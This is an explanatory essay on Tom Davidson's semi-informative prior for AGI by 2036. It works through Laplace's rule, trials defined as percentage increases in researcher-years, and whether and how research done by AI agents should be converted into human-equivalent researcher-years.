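# Does research done by AI systems count toward the researcher-years used to forecast AGI?

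## How does counting researcher-years give a probability of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Forecasters estimate when it will arrive in two broad ways. An inside view starts from how AI works and how far it has come, such as how much computation a human-level system would need or which problems remain unsolved. An outside view starts from similar past cases and a few simple inputs. One outside-view method counts the research effort that people have already put into AI without producing AGI, and uses it to estimate how likely further effort is to succeed. It measures effort in researcher-years, each of which is one year of work by one human researcher. AI systems now do part of the research, so it is no longer obvious whose work belongs in the count, and the answer depends on how the calculation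 uses the count.

Tom Davidson developed the calculation at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to find a reasonable prior, meaning a probability to hold before looking at detailed evidence about AI and then adjust in light of it. He focused on the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020.

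### Laplace's rule and what is wrong with it

The method starts with a question from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance p of success, and initially gave every value of p between 0 and 1 equal weight. After N sunrises in N days, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This "rule of succession" adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then takes the fraction that are successes.

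For AGI, by contrast, the record contains only failures. AI research as a field dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. One imaginary success among 66 observations gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. The yearly chance shrinks a little with each further failure, and the total chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 20%.

Davidson thinks this figure is far too high. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so it would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within the field's first year and 91% within its first ten. A sensible forecaster in 1956 would have started lower, knowing that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The rule's early optimism also still raises the estimate today, because only the run of failures has pulled it down.

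Another problem is that the rule's result depends on the length of each trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials, although nothing about AI research differs between the two cases.

### Four inputs and an update rule

Davidson keeps Laplace's machinery but lets the forecaster choose the settings. There are four of them:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success given to the first trial, before any failure. Laplace's value is 1/2.
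- The number of virtual successes sets how fast repeated failure lowers the estimate. Laplace's value is 1, his imaginary success.
- The start date is the point from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition fixes what one attempt consists of: a calendar year, some amount of research labour, or some amount of computation.

Mathematically, Davidson replaces Laplace's flat distribution over p with a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 that is easy to update after each failure. The expected chance of success on the next trial is then

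E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α)

where γ is one divided by the first-trial probability, n is the number of failed trials since the start date, and α is the number of virtual successes. Setting γ = 2 and α = 1 recovers Laplace's rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, γ is 300, and after 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1/364.

When α = 1, most of the terms cancel in the formula for a run of trials. After n failures, the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(γ + n + m − 1). For the 16 years to 2036, this gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which is where Davidson's 4% comes from. Setting γ back to 2 gives 16/81, which is Laplace's 20%.

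Failures lower the estimate proportionally less when the first-trial probability is low. Sixty-four failures lower Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/66, but they lower an estimate of 1/300 only to 1/364. Someone who expected the project to take centuries learns little from six decades without success. For this reason, Davidson denies that the failure so far is strong evidence against AGI by 2036. In his framework, a probability much below 5% has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI is very hard.

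Two of the inputs, the number of virtual successes and the start date, have little effect on the result. Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking which updates look sensible. If the chance starts at 1/100 a year, 50 years of failure lower it to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/150 with one, and only to 1/105 with ten. He thought the first drop much too large and the last much too small, so he favoured values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, going from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable with the brain's first became affordable, raises it from 4.2% to 4.8%.

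The first-trial probability matters a great deal more. A value of 1/1000 gives 1.5% by 2036 and a value of 1/100 gives 8.9%. Davidson drew his preferred value from four groups of comparable cases:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He gave this group the most weight. A 25% chance of success within a century of effort, which he called a conservative estimate, corresponds to 1/300 a year.
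- Technologies that transform work and society. If there have been two such events in history, the chance for AGI should be below about 1/130 a year.
- Other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. Giving all of them a high chance would imply an implausible flood of breakthroughs, which suggests a ceiling of about 1/100.
- Notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians resolve an open one at a rate of about 1/170 a year, though he doubted that AGI resembles a conjecture.

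He settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all of these arguments "fairly weak". (A widely available explainer by the research institute Epoch AI has this number wrong. Epoch AI (2022), in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the calendar-year result for 2036.)

### Why a trial is a percentage increase in effort

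So far, every calendar year has counted the same, whether ten people or ten thousand worked on AI that year. To account for the amount of research, Davidson redefines a trial as a 1% increase in cumulative effort, R, the total researcher-years spent on AI research to date. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000. Since only proportional increases matter, we can also count in doublings of R, each equal to about 70 trials.

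Making each trial a percentage increase in effort, rather than one researcher-year, spreads the probability of AGI over many orders of magnitude of effort. It also gives the same number of trials every year when the workforce grows at a steady rate, so it extends the calendar-year version naturally. Davidson tried making each researcher-year a trial and found that it gives strange forecasts. When the workforce grows exponentially, so does the number of trials per year, and nearly all the probability of AGI falls within one or two orders of magnitude of effort, a window of about 20 years. A forecaster who has no idea how hard AGI is should not be that sure of the date. The next year's chance would also be as high as ever even after 1,000 years of exponentially growing effort had failed.

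Davidson also derives the percentage definition from a standard economic model of research, published by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers at work, and δ is a positive constant. The returns parameter φ describes how past progress changes the productivity of later research. If φ is above 0, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is below 0, ideas get harder to find as the field advances.

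To get from this equation to cumulative effort, divide both sides by A^φ and add up over time. The left side becomes A^(1−φ)/(1−φ). On the right, adding up L over time gives R, so the right side becomes δR. Solving for A gives

A = kR^(1/(1−φ))

where k is another positive constant. Technology is therefore proportional to a fixed power of cumulative effort, and each 1% increase in R raises A by the same percentage, however large R already is. With φ = 0.5 the power is 2, and a 1% rise in R lifts A by 2.01%.

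The derivation works only if φ is below 1. If φ were exactly 1, each researcher-year would raise A by the same percentage, and the definition that Davidson rejected would be right. The evidence that φ is below 1 is that the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. If φ were 1 or above, that growth rate should have risen. Any value of φ below 1 gives the same definition. The value affects the percentage by which A grows when R rises by 1%, but that percentage is the same for every 1% rise.

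Forecasting AGI from A requires a further assumption, that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Jones's model does not cover this, and Davidson concedes that the claim "is not a trivial" one. The simple alternative is that equal absolute increases in A have equal chances of producing AGI. Each successive 1% increase would then be more likely to produce AGI than the one before, whereas Davidson's impression is that striking breakthroughs do not become more frequent per 1% of progress. That impression is thin support for such an important assumption. He adds that the percentage version suits someone whose uncertainty about the difficulty of AGI spans many orders of magnitude, but this reason is based on the forecaster's uncertainty rather than on how technology develops.

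Together, the two results imply that each 1% increase in R has a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. In the continuous version Davidson used for his calculations, the chance that a small increase from R₁ to R₂ produces AGI is proportional to the logarithm of R₂/R₁. He also had to assume that some researcher-years preceded 1956, because otherwise the first researcher-year would have been an infinite percentage increase.

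### How 4% becomes 8%

The new trial needs its own first-trial probability, which Davidson derived from the calendar-year prior. He reasoned that choosing 1/300 a year already assumes a serious research field growing at an ordinary rate. Switching from years to researcher-years should therefore leave the forecast unchanged if AI research grew like a typical field, and raise it if AI research grew faster. Another way to set the probability, which he lists as future work, would be to look up how many researcher-years other great projects took.

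He took typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average rate at which the effective number of researchers in the United States grew from 1930 to 2014. A 4.3% rise in R therefore counts as one of the old calendar-year trials and has the same initial chance of 1/300. His figure for the actual growth of AI research, 11% a year, came from the 2019 edition of the AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Open Philanthropy's shorter summary of the method rounds typical growth to 4% and gives a field one trial a year if it grows at 4% a year, two at 8%, and three at 12%.

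One can check the result by hand. Growth of 11% gives about two and a half trials a year, or about 160 failed trials between 1956 and 2020 and about 40 more trials by 2036. The formula from before gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%, close to the 7.9% Davidson reports. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances of success, so two and a half times as many trials only about doubles the probability.

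The table gives Davidson's results for AGI by 2036 under different growth rates for AI researchers.

| First-trial probability (per calendar year) | Calendar-year trials | 3% growth | 7% growth | 11% growth | 16% growth | 21% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 7.3% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 16% |

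Both growth rates are uncertain. The 11% is the annual growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years, which Davidson used because none of his sources directly reported growth in the number of AI researchers. Other indicators ranged from 3% a year, for one international series on AI publications over its last decade, to 21% a year, for attendance at the largest conferences from 2011 to 2018. The 4.3% could be too low, because small fields may typically grow faster than research as a whole. Doubling it to 8.6% lowers the central result from 7.9% to 5.1%.

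Davidson puts the initial chance of AGI at about 6% per doubling of R. (Converting directly from a 1/300 chance per 4.3% increase in R gives slightly over 5%.) By 2020, after nearly ten doublings without AGI, the same arithmetic gives roughly 3.5% for the next one. At 11% growth, R doubles every six to seven years, or about 2.4 times between 2020 and 2036.

The growth rate of cumulative effort (R) adjusts slowly when the workforce starts growing faster or slower. Davidson works through a case in which the number of researchers grows at 11% until 2020 and at 16% afterwards. R's growth rate rises only gradually towards 16%, because each year's new work is added to a large existing stock. The calculation treats any sudden addition of labour the same way.

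Davidson also left out the losses that occur when many researchers work at once and duplicate each other's efforts. Economists usually represent these losses by raising L to a power below 1. He argued that including them would not change his results, because duplication slows AI research and the typical field alike and his results depend only on the comparison between the two. This argument works when both workforces grow at steady rates, but it does not cover a workforce that suddenly changes size.

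The 8% for researcher-years is separate from Davidson's overall central estimate for 2036, which is also about 8%. The overall estimate is a weighted average, with initial weights of 30% each on calendar-year, researcher-year and computation trials, and 10% on AGI being impossible. Computation trials alone gave 15%. He mentions a trial defined by labour and computation together only as a topic for future research.

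### What the forecaster is allowed to know

Davidson bases the prior on the evidence available to an imagined person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual updates on the inputs to AI research and on whether AGI has arrived, which it has not. This person knows how many years the field has been working, how many researchers it has and how much computation it uses. They also know that science has a good record with ambitious goals and that most experts think AGI is possible in principle.

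The forecaster may not use evidence about the achievements or methods of AI research. This excludes what current systems can do, how quickly they are improving, what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come, and when AI researchers expect AGI. It even excludes the judgment that the best systems are still too weak for AGI to be two or three years away. Davidson accepts that these exclusions make the near-term probabilities too high. His simple, optional correction is to condition on AGI not having arrived by some later date. Ruling out AGI through 2025 lowers his overall estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

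He does not follow the rule completely. To compare the value of researchers and computation, he used a finding about how quickly algorithms had improved on an image-recognition test. He admitted that the rule forbids this, and treated the finding as one extra fact given to the isolated person.

The forecast requires an assumption about future growth in the workforce as well as data on past growth. For his central projections, Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow at 11% a year until 2036 and at about 4% after that. He writes in a note to an appendix that at the current pace most of the human population would soon be AI researchers. He expects their number to level off by 2100, when the United Nations projects that world population will stop growing. In another note, he calculates that slightly faster growth of 12.9% a year for 80 years would turn about 22,000 researchers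 into 360 million, around 5% of the present world population.

Levelling off has a large effect on the long-run forecast. Once the workforce is constant, each year adds the same amount to an ever larger total, so 1% increases in that total become rarer. Davidson calculated that if researcher numbers grow at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stay flat, there is a 67% probability that AGI takes more than 150 years of effort and a 41% probability that it takes more than 1.2 million years. He says these figures are approximate, but they imply that most of the probability left after 2100 is for futures in which AGI practically never comes.

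Davidson adds in parentheses at the end of the note on levelling off that his expectation holds only if "we do not increase the number of effective researchers using AI systems". So he saw in 2021 that AI could add to the research workforce, and he thought this would upset his forecast of human numbers. He did not say how to count such researchers, and he raised the point only about the distant plateau. He made no allowance for AI labour in the notes that set out the growth rates of 11% and 4%.

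## Should research done by AI systems be added to the count?

The forecast depends on how fast research effort grows in AI compared with an ordinary field. If AI systems supply a fast-growing share of that effort, leaving them out of the count makes the probability of AGI too low. But adding their work makes the probability too high if the calculation already covers it elsewhere. On balance, the arguments favour adding AI labour, meaning research work done by AI systems, such as coding, running experiments and choosing what to try. However, a forecaster should add only the part that exceeds what ordinary tools contribute in other fields, and has to adjust other parts of the calculation at the same time.

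Davidson did not argue for either answer in 2021. In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. Readers have to search for the assumption that researchers are people. In his reply to two other reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, Davidson discusses whether AI research resembles a series of trials at all. Neither point settles whose work belongs in the count, so most of the arguments have no published advocate.

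### What the growth equation requires

The main reason for counting AI labour comes from the growth equation behind the method, dA/dt = δLA^φ. Here L is the amount of research being done at a given time, and deriving cumulative effort (R) from L does not require that people do the research. If AI systems do some of the research and R omits it, technology (A) will grow more than expected from R. A 1% increase in R will then no longer correspond to a fixed percentage increase in A, so the reason for treating each such increase as an equal trial no longer holds.

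Counting only people could cause a large error. Suppose a field has 1,000 researcher-years behind it and 50 people working in it. They add 5% to the total in a year, or about five trials. If AI systems also do nine times as much research as the people, equivalent to 450 more researchers, the total rises by 50% in the year, or about 41 trials. Someone who counted only people would miss 36 of them.

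Counting only people can even make research appear to slow down when it hasn't. If the same field replaces 20 of its 50 researchers with AI systems that do their work equally well, research continues at the same pace, but the yearly increase in the count drops from 5% to 3%.

Davidson's choices also suggest that he cared about effective research and used the number of people as a stand-in. He wrote that the ideal growth rate for AI researchers would control for their quality. He also considered counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. Treating each of those nearly 7,000 years as a full trial would lower the probability of AGI by 2036 to 0.22%, which he thought misleading because technology advanced so slowly in ancient times. So he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. These weightings reduced the years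 before 1956 to 168, 220 and 139 trials respectively, and brought the probability back to around 3%. He considered technological progress the most relevant of the three and the hardest to measure. By the same reasoning, the number of people is a good measure of effort only while it grows in proportion to the research they produce.

One can reply that the equation has no term for machines, so it can't be used to show that AI systems belong in L. Researchers in the historical data worked with computers and instruments, but L counted only the people, and the effects of their equipment ended up in δ and φ.

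Growth economists have since put machines into the equation explicitly. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks that either people or machines can do, drawing on a family of growth models that includes one by Philippe Aghion and colleagues from 2019. (He is not the Charles Jones who published the 1995 equation.) His version is

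dZ/dt = ζZ^φ [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ below 0

where Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, ζ is a constant, and φ plays the same part as before. The tasks are spread along a line from 0 to 1, and r(j) is the amount of work that gets done on task j. The parameter θ sets how badly a shortage of work on one task holds up all the others.

If people do every task and divide their time evenly, the expression in brackets reduces to the number of researchers multiplied by a constant, which gives the 1995 equation. So L could represent all the work that goes into research while people did nearly all of it. Once machines take over some tasks, the quantity to add up over time is the whole expression in brackets, including the machines' work.

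Because θ is below 0, an extra hour of AI work adds a lot if it relieves a shortage and little if another task is the bottleneck, so the bracket is not a simple sum of people and machines. This supports counting what AI systems contribute, but not counting each AI system as one researcher.

### Compilers, search engines and simulation

Researchers have long handed work to machines. Compilers took over translating programs into machine instructions, search engines took over much of the work of finding earlier results, and simulations replaced some physical experiments. Nobody counted these tools as researchers. Someone who now counts AI systems seems to be changing the rules just when doing so raises the forecast.

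Jones gives this objection some support. His model treats AI in the same way as other machines, such as microscopes, telescopes and thermometers. He also points out that computers already far outperform people at arithmetic, statistical modelling and storing information.

The objection matters because the method compares AI research with an ordinary field, and ordinary fields were also getting better tools throughout the period used to set the 4.3% benchmark. If we count machines' work in AI research but not in the ordinary field, AI research will look more unusual than it is.

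Suppose that better tools add 2% a year to what each researcher achieves, both in AI and in the ordinary field. The 2% is an invented figure, used only for illustration. Effort then grows at about 13% a year in AI instead of 11%, and at 6.3% in the ordinary field instead of 4.3%. The ratio of the two growth rates falls from about 2.6 to 2.1, which lowers the hand-calculated chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to about 7%. Counting tools that improve research equally in both fields therefore lowers the forecast slightly.

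The best reply to the objection accepts this but holds that AI labour may differ from earlier tools. Leaving compilers out did little harm because every field had them or something like them, so their effects roughly cancelled in the comparison. The effects of AI labour will not cancel if it adds more to AI research each year than better tools used to add to ordinary fields. Any excess would be a real difference between AI research and the benchmark, like the faster growth of the human workforce in AI research, and the method is meant to account for such differences.

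I think this reply works, but it makes forecasting harder because the forecaster now needs an estimate of how much ordinary tools contributed in the past. The 4.3% benchmark does not include one.

### Autocomplete, an assistant and a chooser of experiments

We could try to avoid that estimate by counting machines that replace a researcher on a task, since those do research themselves, and leaving out tools that make a researcher more productive.

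The distinction between replacing people and making them more productive is hard to maintain, because a tool usually makes people more productive overall by replacing them on one task. A compiler replaces programmers at writing machine instructions, so they get more done. Whether we call this replacement depends on how finely we divide the work. Jones allows a task to be as broad as collecting and analysing data or as narrow as applying one particular technique. Almost every useful tool replaces somebody if tasks are narrow, but hardly any AI system does if they are very broad.

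Another test is to count AI labour only if research would continue after all the people left. This test is clear, but it would add AI labour too late to help forecast AGI. In Jones's equation, progress falls to zero when any share of the tasks gets no work, so a system that did 99% of research tasks would still count as a tool. AI labour would enter the count only when AI could do every research task, and by then AGI would have more or less arrived.

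It makes more sense to count a machine's research by how much it contributes than by what kind of machine it is. A consistent rule would be to estimate how many more human researchers the field would need to do the same research without the machine, then exclude whatever matches the growth that ordinary tools bring to other fields.

Autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines of code while a programmer types. It saves some time, as the compiler did. If the saving is about as large as the gains that ordinary fields get from their own new tools, it doesn't affect the comparison with those fields and adds nothing to the count. An autocomplete that doubled everyone's output in two years would add to the count, even though the programmer would still make every decision.

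An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. Suppose a researcher describes an experiment, and an agent writes the code, runs it and returns the results. A count of people would include a junior researcher who did this work. If we leave out the agent, two laboratories that do identical research get different counts because one uses a person for this work and the other uses an agent. I think this is the clearest case for counting AI labour.

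A fair reply is that simple scripts have run batches of specified experiments for decades and nobody counted them. Under the rule, scripts, like compilers, belong in the count in principle, but most of their contribution cancels against similar automation elsewhere. The agent counts for more if it does work that scripts could not. It may still count for much less than its hours suggest, because someone has to think of the experiments and interpret the results, and once that person is fully occupied, a second agent adds little.

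The last case is an agent that chooses its experiments as well as running them. Jones treats defining a research question as one task among others, and his tasks include both creative search and carrying out the work. He concedes that such a broad treatment can lose some insights. One might still want to reserve the word "researcher" for whoever chooses the experiments, since that choice seems more central to research than writing code does.

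The rule proposed here counts this agent in the same way as the others, but its contribution can become larger because the supply of new experiments no longer depends on how many people are available to think of them. A count restricted to people would be least accurate for this kind of agent. The agent gets no credit merely for choosing experiments, because the rule is based on contributions and a thousand experiments on worthless ideas would not change A. People also pick bad experiments, so the fair comparison is with an average human researcher.

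### Counting the same progress through φ

Past progress in AI can help later research by providing better research tools. The returns parameter φ may therefore already cover what AI systems contribute, in which case adding their work to L would count it twice.

To see when this happens, suppose that AI systems multiply each researcher's output by A^b, where b is some positive number. Total research input is then L × A^b, and we can write the growth equation as

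dA/dt = δ(LA^b)A^(φ−b)

Multiplying the two powers of A together gives the original equation, so the two versions are equivalent. One includes AI's contribution in φ, and the other counts it as labour and reduces φ by the same amount. Counting it as labour without reducing φ would count it twice.

This mistake affects the forecast through the chance per trial, even though the definition of a trial is the same for any φ below 1 and the forecaster never has to estimate φ. For example, if φ = 0.5 and b = 0.3, counting only people makes A grow in proportion to R². If we count total input, the remaining returns parameter is 0.2, and A grows in proportion to cumulative total input to the power 1.25. For both to be true of the same technology, total input must grow by about 1.6% whenever the people-only count grows by 1%.

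The larger count therefore gives 1.6 times as many trials for the same history. If we also divide the initial chance per trial by 1.6, the forecast does not change. If we don't, the forecast rises even though we have learned nothing new about the world.

So the objection is correct that a steady contribution from AI, always growing in line with A, gives no reason to raise the forecast above the one from a people-only count. It is much weaker for AI labour that has only recently become important. The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from the twentieth century, when AI systems did almost none of the world's research. Any effect of tools that φ captured in that period came from compilers and similar tools, not from agents, which did not yet exist. A sudden rise in AI labour breaks the steady relation between total input and the number of people, and the two counts then give different forecasts.

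A forecaster can also double-count AI labour through the first-trial probability. Davidson warns that someone may have chosen the calendar-year value while already expecting research inputs to grow unusually quickly, and he advises that person to put more weight on the calendar-year result. Similarly, anyone who chose 1/300 a year while expecting machines to eventually do much of the research has already included AI labour, and would count it twice by adding it again. Davidson says he tried to avoid this double-counting for the growth in inputs that he considered.

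### Counting the same chips in two priors

AI systems run on computer chips, so cheaper or more plentiful chips mean more AI labour. Davidson's overall estimate already gives an initial weight of 30% to a prior based on computation and another 30% to one based on researcher-years. If AI labour is counted in researcher-years, growth in the supply of chips raises the quantities used in both priors.

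How far they overlap depends on what the computation prior measures. A trial in that prior is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Chips that run coding agents don't add to that amount unless they are also used in a record-breaking training run. But Davidson says he would ideally have used all the computation that goes into AI research and development, and chose the largest system because it is easier to measure and forecast. Under the ideal definition, the computation prior would also include every chip that runs AI systems that do research.

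Averaging reduces the problem. The two priors are competing accounts of what drives progress, so a chip counted in both does not create two separate chances of AGI. If AI labour raised the researcher-year result by ten percentage points, the average would rise by only about three. The weights are a more serious problem. Someone who gives 30% to each prior intends to divide the weight between two drivers of progress. If AI systems came to do nearly all the research, the researcher-year prior would mostly follow the supply of chips, and close to 60% of the initial weight would unintentionally depend on that one driver.

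The solution is to combine labour and computation in one prior. Davidson suggests defining its trial as a 1% increase in L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labour, C is computation, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of labour. (This α is unrelated to the number of virtual successes.) Each hour of chip time would count only once, towards L if spent running AI researchers and towards C if spent training and testing new systems. This prevents double-counting, but the forecaster must choose a value for α and a new first-trial probability, and Davidson leaves open how to estimate that probability.

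Even if AI labour is left out, the two priors are not separate, because Davidson derived one version of the computation prior from the researcher-year prior. To convert between them, he used the image-recognition finding mentioned earlier. Over seven years, better algorithms had reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings. At 11% growth, cumulative researcher-years had doubled about once in that time, so he took one doubling of researcher-years to be worth about five doublings of computation.

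If somebody repeated this exercise for a period in which AI systems had done half of the work on algorithms, a count of people alone would credit the human researchers with the whole improvement. A doubling of research effort would then look too valuable relative to a doubling of computation, and the computation prior would come out too low. Davidson's result falls as the value assigned to research effort rises. With the central first-trial probability and spending of $100 million on the largest system by 2036, it is 13% if one doubling of researcher-years is worth one doubling of computation, 7.0% if it is worth five and 4.4% if it is worth ten.

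### AI labour as evidence about AI

The remaining objection is that counting research done by AI systems conflicts with the evidence rule, which lets the forecaster know the inputs to AI research but not its achievements. An AI system that can do research is one of those achievements. If the forecaster learns that AI systems now do a tenth of the work, they also learn something about how capable those systems are.

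Davidson applies the rule strictly in a related case. In one extension of the model, AGI requires several separate accomplishments, and he lets the forecaster know only that at least one is still missing, not how many. The ability to do research would presumably be one of these accomplishments, so a figure for AI labour would reveal part of what he wanted to hide from the forecaster.

The best reply is that the inputs already permitted, researchers and computation, also reflect achievement. Davidson acknowledges that the recent rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is evidence of impressive progress, and that his trial definitions do not model this. He also says that a $100 billion training run by 2036 is plausible only if earlier investment shows promising results, yet he includes that figure in his projections. People join a field and companies invest in it partly because it is doing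 well. If that does not disqualify researchers and computation as inputs, it is hard to see why it should disqualify AI labour.

However, measuring AI labour requires knowing what AI systems can do, while counting researchers or adding up computation does not. To turn an AI system's output into researcher-years, we must judge how well it does research, and to project that number forward, we need a view about how quickly it will improve. The reply shows that AI labour qualifies as an input, but it does not give the isolated forecaster a way to measure it. Someone outside would have to measure it and pass on a single figure for total research effort. Davidson's use of the image-recognition finding is a precedent for such an exception.

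A forecaster who adds AI labour to the prior risks counting the same fact twice when later adjusting the prior for detailed evidence about AI. Davidson, for example, took the limits of AI systems in 2021 as a reason to lower the chance of AGI in the next few years. The systems were not close to matching people at many tasks, including scientific research, running a company and writing a novel. If AI systems later become good at research, the same reasoning would raise that chance. Their research ability would then count first as extra research effort and again as a sign that AGI is near. Some of this is legitimate, because research ability both speeds up the work and shows how far the field has come. But the forecaster has to make the later adjustment smaller, basing it only on what the systems' abilities show about AGI beyond the amount of research they are already known to supply.

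## How can AI work be converted into researcher-years?

To add AI labour to the count, a forecaster needs to convert it into human-equivalent researcher-years. One human-equivalent researcher-year is the amount of AI labour that adds as much to research as one more human researcher working for a year. Nobody can observe that amount directly. Five other measurements can stand in for it, but they can differ by a factor of about a hundred for the same laboratory in the same year.

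A hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 researchers, who each work 2,000 hours a year. It also runs 5,000 AI agents day and night, and in a year they finish tasks that would have taken people 1,000,000 hours. Running the agents for the year costs $200 million, while a researcher-year costs $1 million. The laboratory's research goes 1.2 times as fast as it would without AI.

| Conversion | Formula | Calculation | Researcher-years added |
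|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | agents × hours each one runs ÷ hours in a researcher-year | 5,000 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 | 21,900 |
| Task time | human hours the finished tasks would have taken ÷ hours in a researcher-year | 1,000,000 ÷ 2,000 | 500 |
| Spending | AI spending ÷ cost of a researcher-year | $200 million ÷ $1 million | 200 |
| Uplift | (uplift − 1) × human researcher-years | (1.2 − 1) × 1,000 | 200 |
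| Speed-up | (speed-up^(1/λ) − 1) × human researcher-years | (1.2² − 1) × 1,000 | 440 |

In the uplift row, 1.2 is the factor by which the human workforce would have to grow to match what the laboratory achieves with AI. In the speed-up row, 1.2 is a gain in speed, and speed is assumed to rise only with the square root of the workforce (λ, the parallelisation exponent, is 0.5).

### Running time and task time

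Running time is the easiest of these to collect, because it needs only the laboratory's logs. The conversion assumes that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a researcher does, and there is no good reason to believe this. Agents may spend hours waiting for a computation or repeating each other's work. The total also depends on how the laboratory divides work among agents, since splitting one agent's job among ten smaller agents can increase running time tenfold while the work stays the same. Running time can also undercount, because an agent that does a researcher's day of work in ten minutes is credited with only ten minutes.

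In the hypothetical laboratory, the agents run for 43.8 million hours and finish work that would take humans 1 million hours, so about 44 hours of running time replace one human hour. This ratio changes whenever a better model comes out, so running time can't be used to measure even how fast AI labour is growing.

Task time avoids these problems by counting what the agents finished. It requires a list of completed tasks and an estimate of how long each would have taken a person. The estimates can come from timing people on similar tasks or from asking experts, and they depend on who that person is. Someone who knows the laboratory's software may need an hour for a repair that would take a skilled newcomer a day.

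Suppose an agent fails at a task three times and succeeds on the fourth attempt. Running time and spending include all four attempts, while task time includes the task once. Task time is the better measure here, since the failures probably added little to research. However, it leaves out the time people spend writing instructions, checking results and repairing mistakes. The count already includes the 1,000 researchers in full, so the hours they spend on this work must be subtracted from the agents' total.

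A bigger difficulty is that cheap labour changes what people ask for. A task that takes an agent ten minutes may be worth doing even if nobody would have paid a researcher to spend two days on it. Measuring by task time would still count it as two days of work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives examples from his workplace, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. He considers the possibility that such code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code.

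Kwa also derives a lower limit for the value of AI-assisted work. If AI makes a task 25 times faster and a researcher chooses it over more central work, the task should be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, as much as central work that takes equally long by hand. Otherwise the researcher would have done better to do the central work. The limit fails if people choose tasks for reasons other than value, and Kwa suspects that some do, because writing code with AI is fun.

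Correcting for supervision and low-value work can halve the result. Suppose that the laboratory's researchers spend 150,000 hours supervising agents, and that 400,000 of the million task hours went on work worth a tenth of the time credited to it. That leaves 600,000 + 40,000 − 150,000 = 490,000 hours, or 245 researcher-years instead of 500. These figures are invented, and a real laboratory would have to measure its own.

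### Spending, and what the historical benchmark includes

The spending conversion relies on the laboratory's judgment of what AI is worth. A laboratory that manages its budget well will buy AI labour until another dollar spent on it produces as much research as another dollar spent on people. At that point, the last $1 million of AI spending is worth one researcher-year. This method needs accounts that separate the cost of running AI researchers from the cost of training and testing new systems.

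This reasoning applies only to the last dollar. Earlier dollars probably went to tasks where AI was a bargain, so the conversion tends to give too low a total. The total also falls when agents become cheaper to run, even if the laboratory keeps the same agents doing the same work. If the price halves, a count of 200 researcher-years drops to 100. But a laboratory that overestimates its agents will spend too much on them and get too high a count.

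Despite these faults, spending has the large advantage that economists also used it to measure the historical benchmark. Davidson's 4.3% benchmark is the growth rate of the "effective number of researchers", which, despite its name, is a measure of spending. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started with national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. They divided it by the average earnings of people with at least four years of college. The result grew 23-fold from the 1930s, or 4.3% a year.

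The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes economic research, describes the result as the number of scientists a country or industry could employ if it spent its whole research budget on hiring them. It notes that this is not a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. Bloom and colleagues accept this but argue that dividing by the wage is still a good approach. They say spending is arguably better than a headcount because it weights each input by its price. If a field expands by hiring less talented people, for example, their lower pay reduces their weight. When it applies the measure to individual firms, the OECD lists the inclusion of equipment as an advantage.

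So the 4.3% already includes what ordinary fields spent on computers and instruments, which makes it easier to separate AI labour from ordinary tools. A forecaster who converts AI labour by spending counts it the same way the benchmark counts every other machine, and doesn't need to estimate spending on ordinary tools separately. The benchmark leaves out any value those tools had beyond their price, but the spending conversion leaves this out for AI too. The argument that historical figures for research input covered only people is also wrong for this series.

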